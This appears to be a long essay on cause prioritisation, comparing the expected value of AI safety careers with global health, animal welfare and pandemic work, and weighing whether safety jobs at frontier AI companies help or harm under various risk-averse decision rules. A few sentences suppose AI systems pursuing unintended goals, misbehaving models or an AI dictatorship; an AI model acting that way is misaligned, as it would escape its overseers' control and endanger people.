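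scale = good done ÷ fraction solved

solvability = fraction solved ÷ proportional growth in effort

neglectedness = proportional growth in effort ÷ number of people added

Multiplying the three factors cancels out the fraction solved and the growth in effort, leaving the good done per extra person. The formula requires estimates of how much good solving the whole problem would do, how much of the problem a doubling of effort would solve, and how many people already work on it. 80,000 Hours expects a doubling to solve 10% to 100% of a problem where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow.

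For AI safety, a baseline risk of 10% puts 800 million present lives at stake in expectation. The field had about 1,100 people in late 2025, and Hazem chose a 5% reduction in risk per doubling. For global health, 80,000 Hours estimates that around 10 million people a year in poorer countries die of illnesses that are very cheap to prevent or manage, which is 400 million over a forty-year career. Millions of people work on the problem, but the table uses a figure of one million, which favours global health. The estimate that a doubling would prevent half the deaths is a guess.

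| | AI safety | Global health |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving the problem | 800 million | 400 million |
| Share solved by doubling the workforce | 5% | 50% |
| People already working on it | 1,100 | 1 million |
| Lives saved by one more person | 36,000 | 200 |

The researcher saves about 180 times as many lives as the health worker. Nearly all of this advantage comes from neglectedness. AI safety is twice as large in scale and a tenth as tractable, but it has about 1/900 as many people working on it. The logarithmic formula from 2022 gives 54,000 lives for the researcher instead of 36,000, because the first people in a doubling add more than the last.

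*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. A small field is a good sign if others have ignored the problem for bad reasons, but a field can also be small because nobody knows what to do. The headcount also depends on how the field is defined. 80,000 Hours says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks from AI. If the table used 10,000, AI's advantage would fall to 20 times. With the original headcount and the sceptics' baseline of 0.12%, it would fall to about two times.

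The same calculation in money has a different weakness, because it compares AI safety with health spending that is much less cost-effective than malaria nets. About $300 billion a year goes to global health, by an older estimate, and at most about $1 billion goes to AI alignment and control. Doubling the AI spending for ten years would cost $10 billion and save 40 million lives in expectation, or one life for every $250. Doubling the health spending would save one life for every $60,000. Even if it prevented all 10 million deaths a year, each life saved would cost $30,000, more than five times what GiveWell pays to save a life with nets.

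"Global health" as a whole is a poor stand-in for its best charities. AI safety's advantage falls from 240 times to 22 times when the comparison is with nets at $5,500. 80,000 Hours warns that malaria will look more pressing than global health simply because it is a well-chosen part of global health.

80,000 Hours converts the factors into scores, in which two points represent a tenfold difference, and adds them. It is reasonably confident in a gap of four points, which is a hundredfold difference, and treats three or fewer as a close call. AI safety's 180-fold advantage over global health in general equals 4.5 points, so AI safety clearly ranks higher by this rule. Its 22-fold advantage over the best health charities equals 2.7 points, which makes that choice close.

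The scores also include a judgement about future people. They count lowering the risk of extinction by 0.001% as equal to saving a million years of healthy life every year. If we count only people now alive and give each another forty years, lowering the risk saves 3.2 million years of life, while saving a million years annually adds up to 40 million over the same period. The scores therefore give extinction about 12 times the weight it would have if only present lives counted.

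### Where the hundredfold claim comes from

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* claims that choosing the right problem could increase a person's impact by over 100 times. The claim began with a comparison of poverty in rich and poor countries. The world's poorest people live on about a twentieth of what someone at the US poverty line has, so the same money should help them about 20 times as much. Choosing the best health programmes instead of typical ones multiplies the benefit by perhaps five.

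Some evidence supports a difference of this size. Britain's health service and many US agencies will spend over $1 million to save a life, while 80,000 Hours estimates that GiveWell's best charities can do it for about $3,000, a 300-fold gap. Treatments within global health also differ widely. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd says that data the philosopher Toby Ord showed him led to the founding of 80,000 Hours. In that data, the best health treatments did about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median and 15,000 times as much as the worst. The estimate for the top treatment contained errors, but the best treatments remained far ahead after correction.

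The comparison is slightly unfair to programmes in rich countries because it matches a typical one there with one of the best elsewhere. If both are among the best of their kind, 80,000 Hours estimates that the difference is about 20-fold. Someone already running an excellent programme in Chicago should therefore expect switching to increase their impact by much less than the headline figure suggests.

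80,000 Hours then argues that work on AI risk is plausibly another 100 times as valuable as work on global health. AI risk receives under 1% as much investment, which alone would make extra work 100 times as effective if returns are logarithmic and the problems are equally large. The organisation describes 100 as an attempt to balance this against the larger scale of an existential risk, which raises the estimate, and its lower tractability, which reduces it.

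80,000 Hours' one calculation in lives gives a smaller advantage. If 10,000 people lower the risk by one percentage point, they save 80 million lives, or 8,000 each. That is one microdoom per person, which 80,000 Hours thinks is perhaps 20 times what someone could achieve by earning to give for global health. This implies that the donor would save 400 lives, which costs $2.2 million with bed nets, or $55,000 a year for forty years.

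The 8,000 is an average, but it happens to be close to the marginal contribution of someone joining now. On a logarithmic curve that reaches one percentage point at 10,000 people, the next person to join the current 1,100 saves about 7,900 lives. The 10,000th saves about 870, only twice as many as the donor.

Multiplying the two steps, each a factor of 100, makes AI work 10,000 times as valuable as typical work on a US social issue. Yet 80,000 Hours claims only that work on its top problems is 100 to 1,000 times as valuable as work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. Its framework sometimes produces differences of 10,000 times, but it doesn't believe them, because a very high score may reflect an unnoticed mistake and work on an unpromising problem can turn out to be useful. 80,000 Hours is applying Karnofsky's argument for shrinking very high estimates, using judgement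 instead of a formula, and the argument is a good reason to prefer the lower range.

### How personal fit enters

Someone comparing problems for themselves can add up to four points for personal fit. A person with no relevant skills or motivation gets zero, a reasonably suited person gets two, and a potential world leader in the field gets four. Personal fit can therefore change the result by a factor of 100, as much as the choice of problem can. 80,000 Hours supports this by claiming that top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

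Suppose a brilliant malaria scientist would be only competent at AI safety. Personal fit then adds four points to the health career and two to the AI career, so the AI career's advantage shrinks from the 180-fold in the table to 18-fold. If the scientist would hate AI research and be bad at it, the advantage nearly disappears. Fit matters less for someone earning to give, because the charity receives their money and not their skills.

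People often don't know how well they would fit the work. One of 80,000 Hours' examples is Neel Nanda, who as a mathematics student expected to go into finance or take a master's degree and was sceptical of arguments about the far future. The organisation introduced Nanda to researchers and helped find several internships. Nanda now leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internal workings of AI models. Advice organisations publicise their successes, so this example doesn't show what a typical student can expect, but it does suggest trying the work before rating one's own fit as zero.

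### From global health to AI

80,000 Hours published its first ranking in January 2014, with ratings out of five that didn't correspond to any exact scale. In *Which cause is most effective?* (2014), it called the ratings "informed guesses". The next table compares some of them with the order that Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January 2026.

| Cause in 2014 | Importance | Tractability | Uncrowdedness | Place in 2014 | Place in 2026 |
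|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on which causes matter most | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Not listed |
| Promoting effective altruism | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Not listed |
| Global catastrophic risks, including AI | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | AI 1 and 2, pandemics 3 |
| Ending factory farming | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Global health | 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

Global health already ranked below catastrophic risks in 2014, but its total score was only one point lower. The main weakness of work on catastrophic risks was tractability, because there was "a huge amount of uncertainty" about what would reduce them. AI was one of the risks listed, along with asteroids and synthetic biology.

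By 2016, 80,000 Hours had decided that AI would probably be the most transformative technology of our lifetimes. That March, a Google DeepMind program beat a top human player at the board game Go. Bostrom had predicted in 2014 that this would take ten years.

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its announcement, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, argued that AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030 and that people could influence it most before laws and norms settled. The organisation admitted that it was "taking a bet". It would keep its older material online and still list some jobs outside AI, but would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI.

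In June, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) added the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power, and placed it near the top. It also removed the two leading causes of 2014, promoting effective altruism and research on priorities. 80,000 Hours still considered them important, but found it confusing to rank them alongside the problems they were meant to help solve.

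The argument for working on AI now includes other dangers besides the possibility that a machine might pursue the wrong goals. Qureshi (2026), in *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields and so transform society, perhaps within decades or less. This would create several serious dangers at once, and few people are working on them. The earlier calculations of how much one person could reduce risk cover only part of what a career in AI safety might achieve, and Qureshi doesn't estimate the rest.

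80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* currently advises most readers to "seriously consider dropping what they're doing" to help advanced AI go well. It makes exceptions for people who can't change careers now, who are much better suited to another problem, or who doubt the arguments. For those who can't switch, Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, recommends projects that ordinary citizens can help with, arguing that politicians fear public opinion.

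The case for this advice weakens if many readers follow it. Nine thousand newcomers would make the field about nine times as large and reduce the value of adding one more person by roughly the same factor. 80,000 Hours accepts that its list would have to change if everyone followed it, but expects most people not to.

Concentrating on AI also makes the rest of the ranking less reliable. 80,000 Hours no longer investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and warns that its views on them probably won't stay current. For example, a new discovery in animal welfare might not move that cause up the list, because nobody at the organisation would be looking for it.

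Outsiders can't easily check 80,000 Hours' ranking. *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank* quotes the organisation's description of its process: one person gathers opinions from inside and outside the organisation, then decides the official position. The advisers it surveys include generalists "who share our values", so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different values. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, a reader points out that some lower-ranked problems seem to have ratings comparable to those of problems ranked above them.

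### The case for three other causes

Global health work has measurable results. Oral rehydration, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea, cut the death rate among patients from 30% to 3%. Annual deaths from diarrhoea fell from 4.6 million to 1.6 million. That is 3 million fewer deaths a year, more than the roughly 2 million a year caused by all the wars and political famines of the twentieth century. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, puts the lives saved through GiveWell first among effective altruism's achievements.

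Measurement also lets people find their mistakes. GiveWell found the errors in the data that had impressed Todd, but nobody can run a trial to check whether Salamon's estimate was too high by a factor of ten or ten thousand. A person who chooses global health accepts a smaller estimated benefit in return for much stronger evidence that the benefit is real. 80,000 Hours concedes that progress is much harder to recognise in AI safety, and that people in the field disagree radically about what to do.

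Factory farming affects far more individuals. 80,000 Hours says that around a trillion animals die in factory farms each year, although the note behind this figure gives a range of 400 billion to 3 trillion for all the vertebrates that people kill. In 2014 it used a figure of 60 billion animals raised for food. Even 60 billion is more than seven times the human population. Philanthropists spend only about $400 million a year on ending factory farming.

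Some of the work has been extremely cheap. Campaigns costing about $85 million over ten years persuaded hundreds of companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and have kept about a billion hens out of cages. That is 8.5 cents per hen, so the $5,500 it takes to save one person's life with bed nets would have spared about 65,000 hens. Someone who thinks sparing 65,000 hens matters more than saving one person should prefer the campaigns.

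Those figures came from Lewis Bollard, whose employer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded the campaigns and is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. They describe successful past campaigns, and the next one may cost more. Even if the cost rose tenfold, though, the same $5,500 would still spare 6,500 hens. The main objection in the 2014 ranking was that reducing factory farming is probably not among the best ways to improve the distant future. That objection matters only to someone who gives the distant future great weight.

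Pandemic prevention is a more direct rival, because an engineered pandemic could also threaten humanity's survival. Its advantage is that people know many of the measures that would help. Laboratories could regularly sequence wastewater to catch a new disease early, governments could stockpile better protective equipment, and ultraviolet lamps could disinfect the air in buildings. These measures work against diseases nobody has seen before, whereas researchers disagree about whether any existing method could control a superintelligent AI.

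Pandemics look more or less neglected depending on which spending you count. The world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and limiting outbreaks, but probably under $10 billion of that would help against the worst ones, and under $100 million goes to the efforts that 80,000 Hours considers most effective.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of which spending to count matters. Suppose that the existential risk is 1% from pandemics and 10% from AI, and that doubling the work on each would remove 20% of the pandemic risk and 5% of the AI risk. A doubling then removes 0.2 percentage points of risk from pandemics and 0.5 from AI. If current spending is $10 billion on pandemics and $1 billion on AI, a dollar does 25 times as much good in AI safety as in pandemic prevention. If only $100 million of the pandemic spending counts, a dollar does four times as much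 good in pandemic prevention. The second result is too favourable to pandemic prevention, since doubling $100 million would surely remove less risk than doubling $10 billion. However, a narrower count of useful AI spending would raise the estimate for AI as well.

### Which alternative to compare with

Much of AI safety's apparent advantage over bed nets disappears when the alternative is another way of preventing extinction. If we count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people for the career that lowers the risk by one in ten million, but not for donations, the career looks almost 7 million times as good as giving $20,000 a year to GiveWell's charities for forty years.

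Suppose the same person could lower existential risk half as much, by one in 20 million, through work on pandemics. That career saves 400 present lives, or 500 million if we count future people. Either way, the AI career is twice as good. The size of the future multiplies the value of both careers by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which one is better.

Someone who already gives great weight to future people should therefore compare AI safety with pandemic prevention, preventing war between great powers, and donations to any of these. Compared with GiveWell's charities, almost any work on existential risk would look excellent to them, even work a hundred times less useful than the best available.

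For someone who counts only people now alive, GiveWell's charities are a fair alternative to AI safety, and which does more good depends on the estimates of risk and tractability. 80,000 Hours thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly remain the top problems on this view if transformative AI could arrive as soon as 2030. Global health might come first for someone who also rejects 80,000 Hours' expectations about AI and gives no weight to animals.

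### What effective altruists now favour

People in effective altruism have moved in the same direction as 80,000 Hours, but not as far. In 2015, global health and poverty was clearly the top cause in the movement's regular survey. The *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization* reports that AI risk was tied with global health and poverty for first place. Animal welfare was among the highest-rated causes for the first time, and pandemic prevention was still rated highly, but lower than in the previous survey.

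Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* finds that only AI risk and animal welfare have risen steadily in priority since the survey first included them. Climate change, mental health and nuclear security rose until about 2020 and then fell to their lowest levels in 2024. At least half of respondents thought every cause on the list should receive significant resources, so few would put everything into AI.

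These ratings don't measure career changes, since a person can rate AI risk highly and keep working as a doctor. The clearest figure for careers comes from 80,000 Hours, which says it has helped over 1,000 people shift their careers towards reducing risks from AI. That is nearly as many as the 1,100 full-time workers in the September 2025 count, though some of the 1,000 may work at AI companies or in government jobs that the count left out. The figure may also include people who would have made the shift without help. If 30% of them would otherwise have done something else, the advice added about 300 people to the field.

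## Safety work that may do harm, and more cautious decision rules

Almost every calculation so far assumes that safety work either lowers the risk of AI catastrophe or does nothing. That assumption is most doubtful for jobs at frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. Many safety researchers work there, and some prominent people in the field now want them to leave.

### Working inside an AI company

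The usual argument for taking such a job is that someone less careful would fill it otherwise. A person can accept this argument and still think the company is dangerous. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about AI companies. People had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

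The argument against safety work is that it may speed up AI development or make a reckless company look responsible. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. If he is right, even a company full of people worried about safety will find it hard to slow down alone.

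In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wrote an open letter to staff at frontier AI companies, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

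The heads of the AI companies don't deny the danger. When Bengio briefed the UN Security Council alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, he found their speeches very similar to his own. He says they carry on because they are in a race. They argue that the United States can't let China be first to build AI that improves itself, and each American company believes that only it would use such a system morally. Bengio rejects both arguments. Many employees seem more resigned. According to Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, they have accepted that the race is happening and think the best they can do is make their own work as safe as possible.

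Bengio's letter is also partly a recruitment advertisement, though this doesn't make him wrong. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he writes that it lacks "time, and people like you".

Neither side offers an estimate, and the argument about who would otherwise fill the post can support either side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful researcher at one of these companies would lower the risk by one in ten million through safety work but raise it by two in ten million by helping the company release models faster, a net increase of one in ten million. Suppose also that a careless replacement would raise it by three in ten million overall. By taking the job, the careful researcher lowers the risk by two in ten million if the company would otherwise hire the replacement, but raises it by one in ten million if the post would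 otherwise stay empty.

Companies can replace junior staff fairly easily, but experienced safety researchers are scarce. So the people with the most influence inside a company can rely least on the argument that someone worse would replace them. The argument is weaker still if many people leave together, since a company that can replace one researcher may be unable to replace two hundred. Bengio addressed everyone at once, and people who can coordinate should compare what happens if they all stay with what happens if they all leave.

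### How sign uncertainty changes an estimate

Someone who doesn't know whether their work would do more good or more harm faces sign uncertainty. It enters the calculation like this:

expected risk reduction = q × [p × g − (1 − p) × h]

Here q is the probability that the work has any effect, p is the probability that an effect is good, g is the size of a good effect and h is the size of a bad one. If good and bad effects are equally large, the estimate is multiplied by 2p − 1.

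The next table applies this to the career that saves 800 lives, assuming the career either raises or lowers the risk by one in ten million.

| Chance that the work helps | Expected lives saved | GiveWell-equivalent dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 800 | $4.4 million |
| 90% | 640 | $3.5 million |
| 70% | 320 | $1.8 million |
| 55% | 80 | $440,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | −80 | −$440,000 |

Someone who could instead save 145 lives by donating $20,000 a year for forty years should prefer the safety career only if it has more than about a 59% chance of helping.

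Doubt about whether the work helps or harms can make a career's expected value negative, while the other doubts about these estimates can reduce it a thousandfold but leave it positive. If the expected value is negative, higher stakes increase the expected harm. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people instead of the present population, the expected loss from the career in the last row rises from 80 lives to 100 million.

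A commenter on Hazem's calculator said its biggest omission was the possibility that safety research does net harm. Hazem suggested giving the field a 90% chance of removing 10% of the risk with each doubling and a 10% chance of adding 10%, which would cut the average reduction only from 10% to 8%. The commenter wasn't sure about the percentages and proposed instead that nobody should start a career in AI safety without a theory of why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid doing the same.

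A theory of how safety work could do harm seems more useful than a made-up percentage, because it can change which job a person takes. For example, safety researchers helped develop a way to train language models on people's ratings of their answers. This training makes models better behaved, but it also helped turn them into popular products, which drew more money into the AI race. Someone who thinks it did more harm than good has reason to be wary of research that makes models easier to sell, but may still see great value in research on catching models that misbehave.

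### Rethink Priorities' default figures

The research group Rethink Priorities built the possibility of harm into its cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, a calculator released in 2023 that compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Users enter a range for each uncertain input. The model then draws 150,000 random combinations of values from these ranges and calculates a project's effect in each.

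One of its ready-made examples is a small project on AI misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. By default, the project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, that effect is 70% likely to be good. Out of a thousand such projects, about 964 would do nothing, 25 would help and 11 would do harm.

If good and bad effects are equal in size, the expected value is positive, because 25 is more than 11. But someone who weights harm more than about 2.3 times (70 ÷ 30) as heavily as good should reject the project. Under the default settings, a harmful effect is only about 30% as large as a helpful one, so the weight on harm would have to exceed about 7.8 to justify rejecting it.

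The 70% is a default parameter, not a finding about safety projects. Rethink Priorities had hoped to supply defaults that reflected the best evidence, but its researchers couldn't agree on them, and one told a reader that "you should put very little trust in the default parameters". The assumed size of the project's benefit, a cut in existential risk of between 1 and 55 in a million, is just as uncertain, and another reader thought it far too low.

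When the model includes a long future, its estimate of the expected value of existential risk work is positive in one run and negative in the next, even with 150,000 samples. The average stabilizes only after billions of samples, because it depends on very rare cases in which the project saves or destroys an enormous future. A person has only one career, so they will almost certainly never learn whether their work saved such a future, destroyed it or did neither.

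The model also draws each input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that an unmodeled correlation between two inputs could reverse the result. If projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would spread quickly through space, their expected value might be massively negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the future is equally likely to hold 10 billion people or 10¹⁶, and that a project has a 95% chance of being good in the small future and a 45% chance in the large one. Its average chance of being good is 70%, the same as the default, but nearly all the people are in the large future, where the project is slightly more likely to do harm than good. Safety work that speeds up AI could fit this pattern if fast AI progress is also what would let humanity settle space.

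A simpler calculation from the same research programme, by Laura Duffy, counts only the next three generations. Her colleague, the philosopher Clatterbuck (2024), presents it in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about the programme. According to the surveys Duffy used, researchers typically think an effective project removes between 0.1 and 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of existential risk per billion dollars.

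If a billion dollars reduces existential risk by 10 basis points, it saves 8 million of the people now alive in expectation, at $125 each. In one of Duffy's scenarios, however, a project has only a 20% chance of any effect, and a 55% chance that the effect is good if there is one. If good and bad effects are equally large, the expected reduction falls to 0.2 basis points and the cost rises to $6,250 per life, slightly more than with mosquito nets. The chance of no effect raises the cost fivefold, and the chance of harm raises it another tenfold. Duffy's own results are more favourable to existential risk work because she assumed smaller harms and counted later generations too. She still found it roughly comparable with the nets when a project reduces risk by less than 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, and even under her most favourable assumptions it was only about a hundred times as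 cost-effective.

### Caring about the difference one makes

Giving harm extra weight is a form of risk aversion. People can be risk-averse about two very different things, one of which is the difference they make. Someone with this attitude especially wants to avoid wasting their career or making things worse. Clatterbuck points out that this attitude favours global health over existential risk, since a donor who buys mosquito nets is very likely to do some good.

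Attitude toward risk can reverse which option looks better. In one published run of Rethink Priorities' model, a multibillion-dollar AI project prevented the loss of 154 years of healthy life per $1,000, compared with 21 for a charity that just meets GiveWell's standard. Under the model's risk-averse settings, the AI project scored as low as −56, while the charity never scored below 16.

Giving harm more weight than good is understandable, but it leads to strange choices. Suppose a river will drown ten people if a coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails. Before the toss, an engineer can open a sluice that will save the ten if the coin lands heads but drown nine others if it lands tails. Opening it replaces a 50% chance that ten people die with a 50% chance that nine do, which is plainly better for the people in the valley. But an engineer who gives harm 2.3 times the weight of good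 will leave the sluice shut, because the 4.5 expected deaths from opening it count as about ten, against five expected lives saved.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas use similar cases to argue that wanting to make a difference isn't the same as wanting the world to go well. The engineer rejects an option that is better for the world on any sensible view of risk, because it might leave the engineer responsible for a loss. One can also refuse to open the sluice on the grounds that killing is worse than letting die, but that moral rule would apply even without uncertainty.

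The four philosophers also show that difference-makers can defeat their own purposes as a group. Suppose each of a thousand people can start a project with a 70% chance of saving ten lives and a 30% chance of causing ten deaths. Anyone who weighs harm three times as heavily as good will refuse. But if all thousand go ahead and the projects are independent, they will almost certainly save a net 3,000 to 5,000 lives.

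This second argument is weaker for AI safety because the projects aren't independent. If safety work inside companies mainly helps them race, that is probably true of most people's work there, and adding more people increases the harm instead of averaging it out.

*Better difference-making views* raises the more basic difficulty that aversion to causing harm tends to favour doing nothing. Almost anything a person does might cause a tornado somewhere through a long chain of tiny effects. Doing nothing is just as likely to cause one, but at a different time and place. The two chances cancel for someone maximising expected value, but not for someone averse to causing harm, who gives more weight to the tornado an action causes than to the one it prevents. The same objection applies to giving mosquito nets, so a harm-averse person who took every remote side effect seriously might never give to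 anyone.

One defence of this attitude is that people find meaning in having personally helped someone, and may reasonably want a career in which that is likely. But this reason concerns the life of the person choosing. Clatterbuck for a time found difference-making a plausible basis for decisions, but has since become less inclined towards it.

### Caring about how the world turns out

The other kind of risk aversion is about how the world turns out, regardless of who is responsible. A person with this attitude gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

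The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a precise version. When there are only two possible outcomes:

risk-weighted value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², the person is risk-averse, and values a 50% chance of saving 100 people, and otherwise nobody, the same as saving 25 for certain.

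Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* applies this rule to the choice between causes. In the simplest case, humanity either survives or dies out, and survival is better. Since r(p) always rises with p, any increase in the chance of survival is an improvement. If r(p) = p² and the chance of survival is 90%, a small increase is worth 1.8 times as much as it is to someone who maximises expected value. If the chance is 30%, it is worth only 0.6 times as much. So this kind of caution strengthens the case for safety work if humanity will probably survive, and weakens it if humanity will probably die out.

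The rule also treats a possible backfire differently. It depends only on the overall probability of survival, so the 25 projects that help and the 11 that harm combine into a small net increase, and someone who follows the rule approves of the work. A difference-maker who gives harm three times the weight of good rejects the same work. If good and bad effects are equally large, the two disagree whenever the chance that an effect is good lies between 50% and 75%. Both approve above that range and refuse below it.

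Bengio writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", which sounds like an extreme version of caution about the world. A researcher who took this literally couldn't use it to choose between Anthropic, METR and LawZero, because some risk of catastrophe would remain whichever they chose.

Survival may not be the better outcome, though. Clatterbuck warns against treating extinction as the worst case, since humanity might instead last for a very long time in a terrible state, perhaps under an AI dictatorship or with vast numbers of suffering farm animals or digital minds. If a long and miserable future is the worst outcome, a long and happy one is the best and extinction lies in between, a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the misery. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew shows that Buchak's rule can then recommend hastening extinction. He doesn't endorse doing so, and leaves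 open whether the mistake lies in the values people use in the rule.

How likely a miserable future must be before raising humanity's chance of survival becomes bad depends on other assumptions. Suppose a miserable future would be as bad as a happy one would be good, with extinction halfway between them. The next table shows how likely misery would then have to be if humanity survives.

| Current chance of survival | Maximising expected value | Risk-averse, r(p) = p² |
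|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 29% |
| 10% | 50% | 8% |

For someone who puts the baseline risk at 10%, this amount of caution hardly matters. They would object to safety work only if they thought the long-run future had almost an even chance of being miserable. For someone who thinks humanity has only a 10% chance of surviving, an 8% chance of misery is enough, because a happy future is then unlikely and the risk-averse rule gives unlikely good outcomes very little weight. All these thresholds are lower for anyone who thinks the worst futures are much worse than the best ones are good.

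This makes Pettigrew's argument a serious problem for only a few combinations of beliefs. The argument can also help people choose what to work on. Someone who fears a bad future more than extinction can work on what AI systems value, how people treat digital minds or who controls powerful AI, all of which affect how good the future is if humanity survives, as well as whether it survives.

Caution can also favour spreading one's efforts. Buchak's *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* shows that avoiding risk can be a good reason to divide money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of using a gift well, giving everything to one has a 50% chance of doing some good, while splitting the gift has a 75% chance. Careers are harder to divide, but a safety researcher can donate part of their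 salary to a health charity.

People disagree about which of these rules is right. Rethink Priorities found no decisive argument for any one of them, and decided to calculate expected value alongside Buchak's rule and another risk-averse rule, looking for options that do well under all three. In Duffy's calculations, campaigns for farmed chickens did. The organisation now also runs a fund that divides money between causes, and its newer model ranks charitable funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the projects they support.

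### When nobody knows the probabilities

Buchak's rule still requires a probability. Many people feel they can't give one for the effect of a job at an AI company, or that any number they gave would be falsely precise. One response is to use a range of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single figure.

Suppose a researcher thinks the chance that such a job helps is somewhere between 45% and 80%, and can't narrow it further. If the effect is the usual one in ten million in either direction, the career saves anywhere from −80 to 480 lives. The alternative is to donate and save 145. What the researcher should do now depends on how they use the range:

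- If they judge each option by its worst case, they should donate, since 145 is better than −80.
- If they use the midpoint of 62.5%, the career saves 200 lives and they should take the job.
- If they call one option better only when it wins across the whole range, neither option is better, and they may choose either.

The first rule is a strong form of what Clatterbuck calls ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. People with this attitude prefer actions whose effects are easy to predict. Clatterbuck became more ambiguity-averse while working on the calculations, after seeing that much of the value of existential risk work depended on whether a probability was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in a billion, and that she had no way to tell which was right.

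Clatterbuck suggests that protective equipment and air filters are safe ways to work on pandemic prevention, since they would prevent some disease even if no extreme pandemic came. She considers searching for dangerous new viruses risky because the findings could help someone start a pandemic. She tentatively puts AI governance and model testing among the safer options. She thinks a pause in AI development is riskier because it might let malicious groups get ahead, and that building new abilities for AI agents is riskier still. By this standard, Benton moved to a safer job when he left Anthropic for METR, though an independent evaluator could also make a dangerous model look respectable.

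Philosophers call the deeper version of the problem cluelessness. Every action has consequences that go on for centuries, and nobody can foresee most of them. Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cases, such as holding a door open for a stranger, the action might affect who meets whom and eventually who is born, but there is no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, so it seems fair to ignore them. In complex cases, there are specific reasons to expect large good effects and others to expect large bad ones, and no obvious way to weigh them. A research job at an AI company is a complex case because the researcher may discover how to control a dangerous system, but may also help the company build one sooner.

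Saving a child from malaria also has distant effects, as Karnofsky pointed out, so a donor to a health charity may be as clueless about their overall impact as an AI safety researcher. This weakens the argument that cluelessness favours health charities. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive, or who heavily discounts effects they can't foresee, can avoid most of this cluelessness.

The rule that lets the researcher choose either option may be the most honest of the three, but it offers very little guidance. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who often defends effective altruism, argues that people who refuse to give any number tend to treat a possibility as if its probability were zero. He thinks people can know that a rough positive estimate is better than zero even when they can't defend the exact figure. His argument works well for deciding whether AI might be dangerous,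 but it is less helpful for deciding whether the researcher's effect is positive.

### Thorstad's objection to "nontrivial" probabilities

Chappell's argument leads to a dispute with Thorstad about how to set a probability that nobody knows. Thorstad had argued that a "time of perils", a short period of danger followed by lasting safety, was unlikely. Chappell replied that it doesn't need to be likely, because even a 1% chance of a future with extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. The earlier example with a 5% chance relied on the same reasoning.

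In December 2025, Thorstad named this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". When critics object that a claim is implausible and lacks evidence, a defender gives the claim a small but respectable probability without offering new evidence, then relies on the huge stakes to make the case. Thorstad has three main complaints about this move.

The first is that anyone can invent a scenario like this. He imagines a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever. If that scenario deserved a 1% chance, it would dominate the calculation too. Any number of other invented scenarios would do the same, including some in which survival would be a disaster. The sensible response is to argue about how plausible each one is.

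Thorstad also thinks that very low probabilities are normal for detailed claims about the distant future. There are countless such claims, most contradict each other, and they can't all have a 1% chance of being true. The time of perils hypothesis requires that risk is high now, falls within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and then stays low for a million years or more. He doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even one in 100,000.

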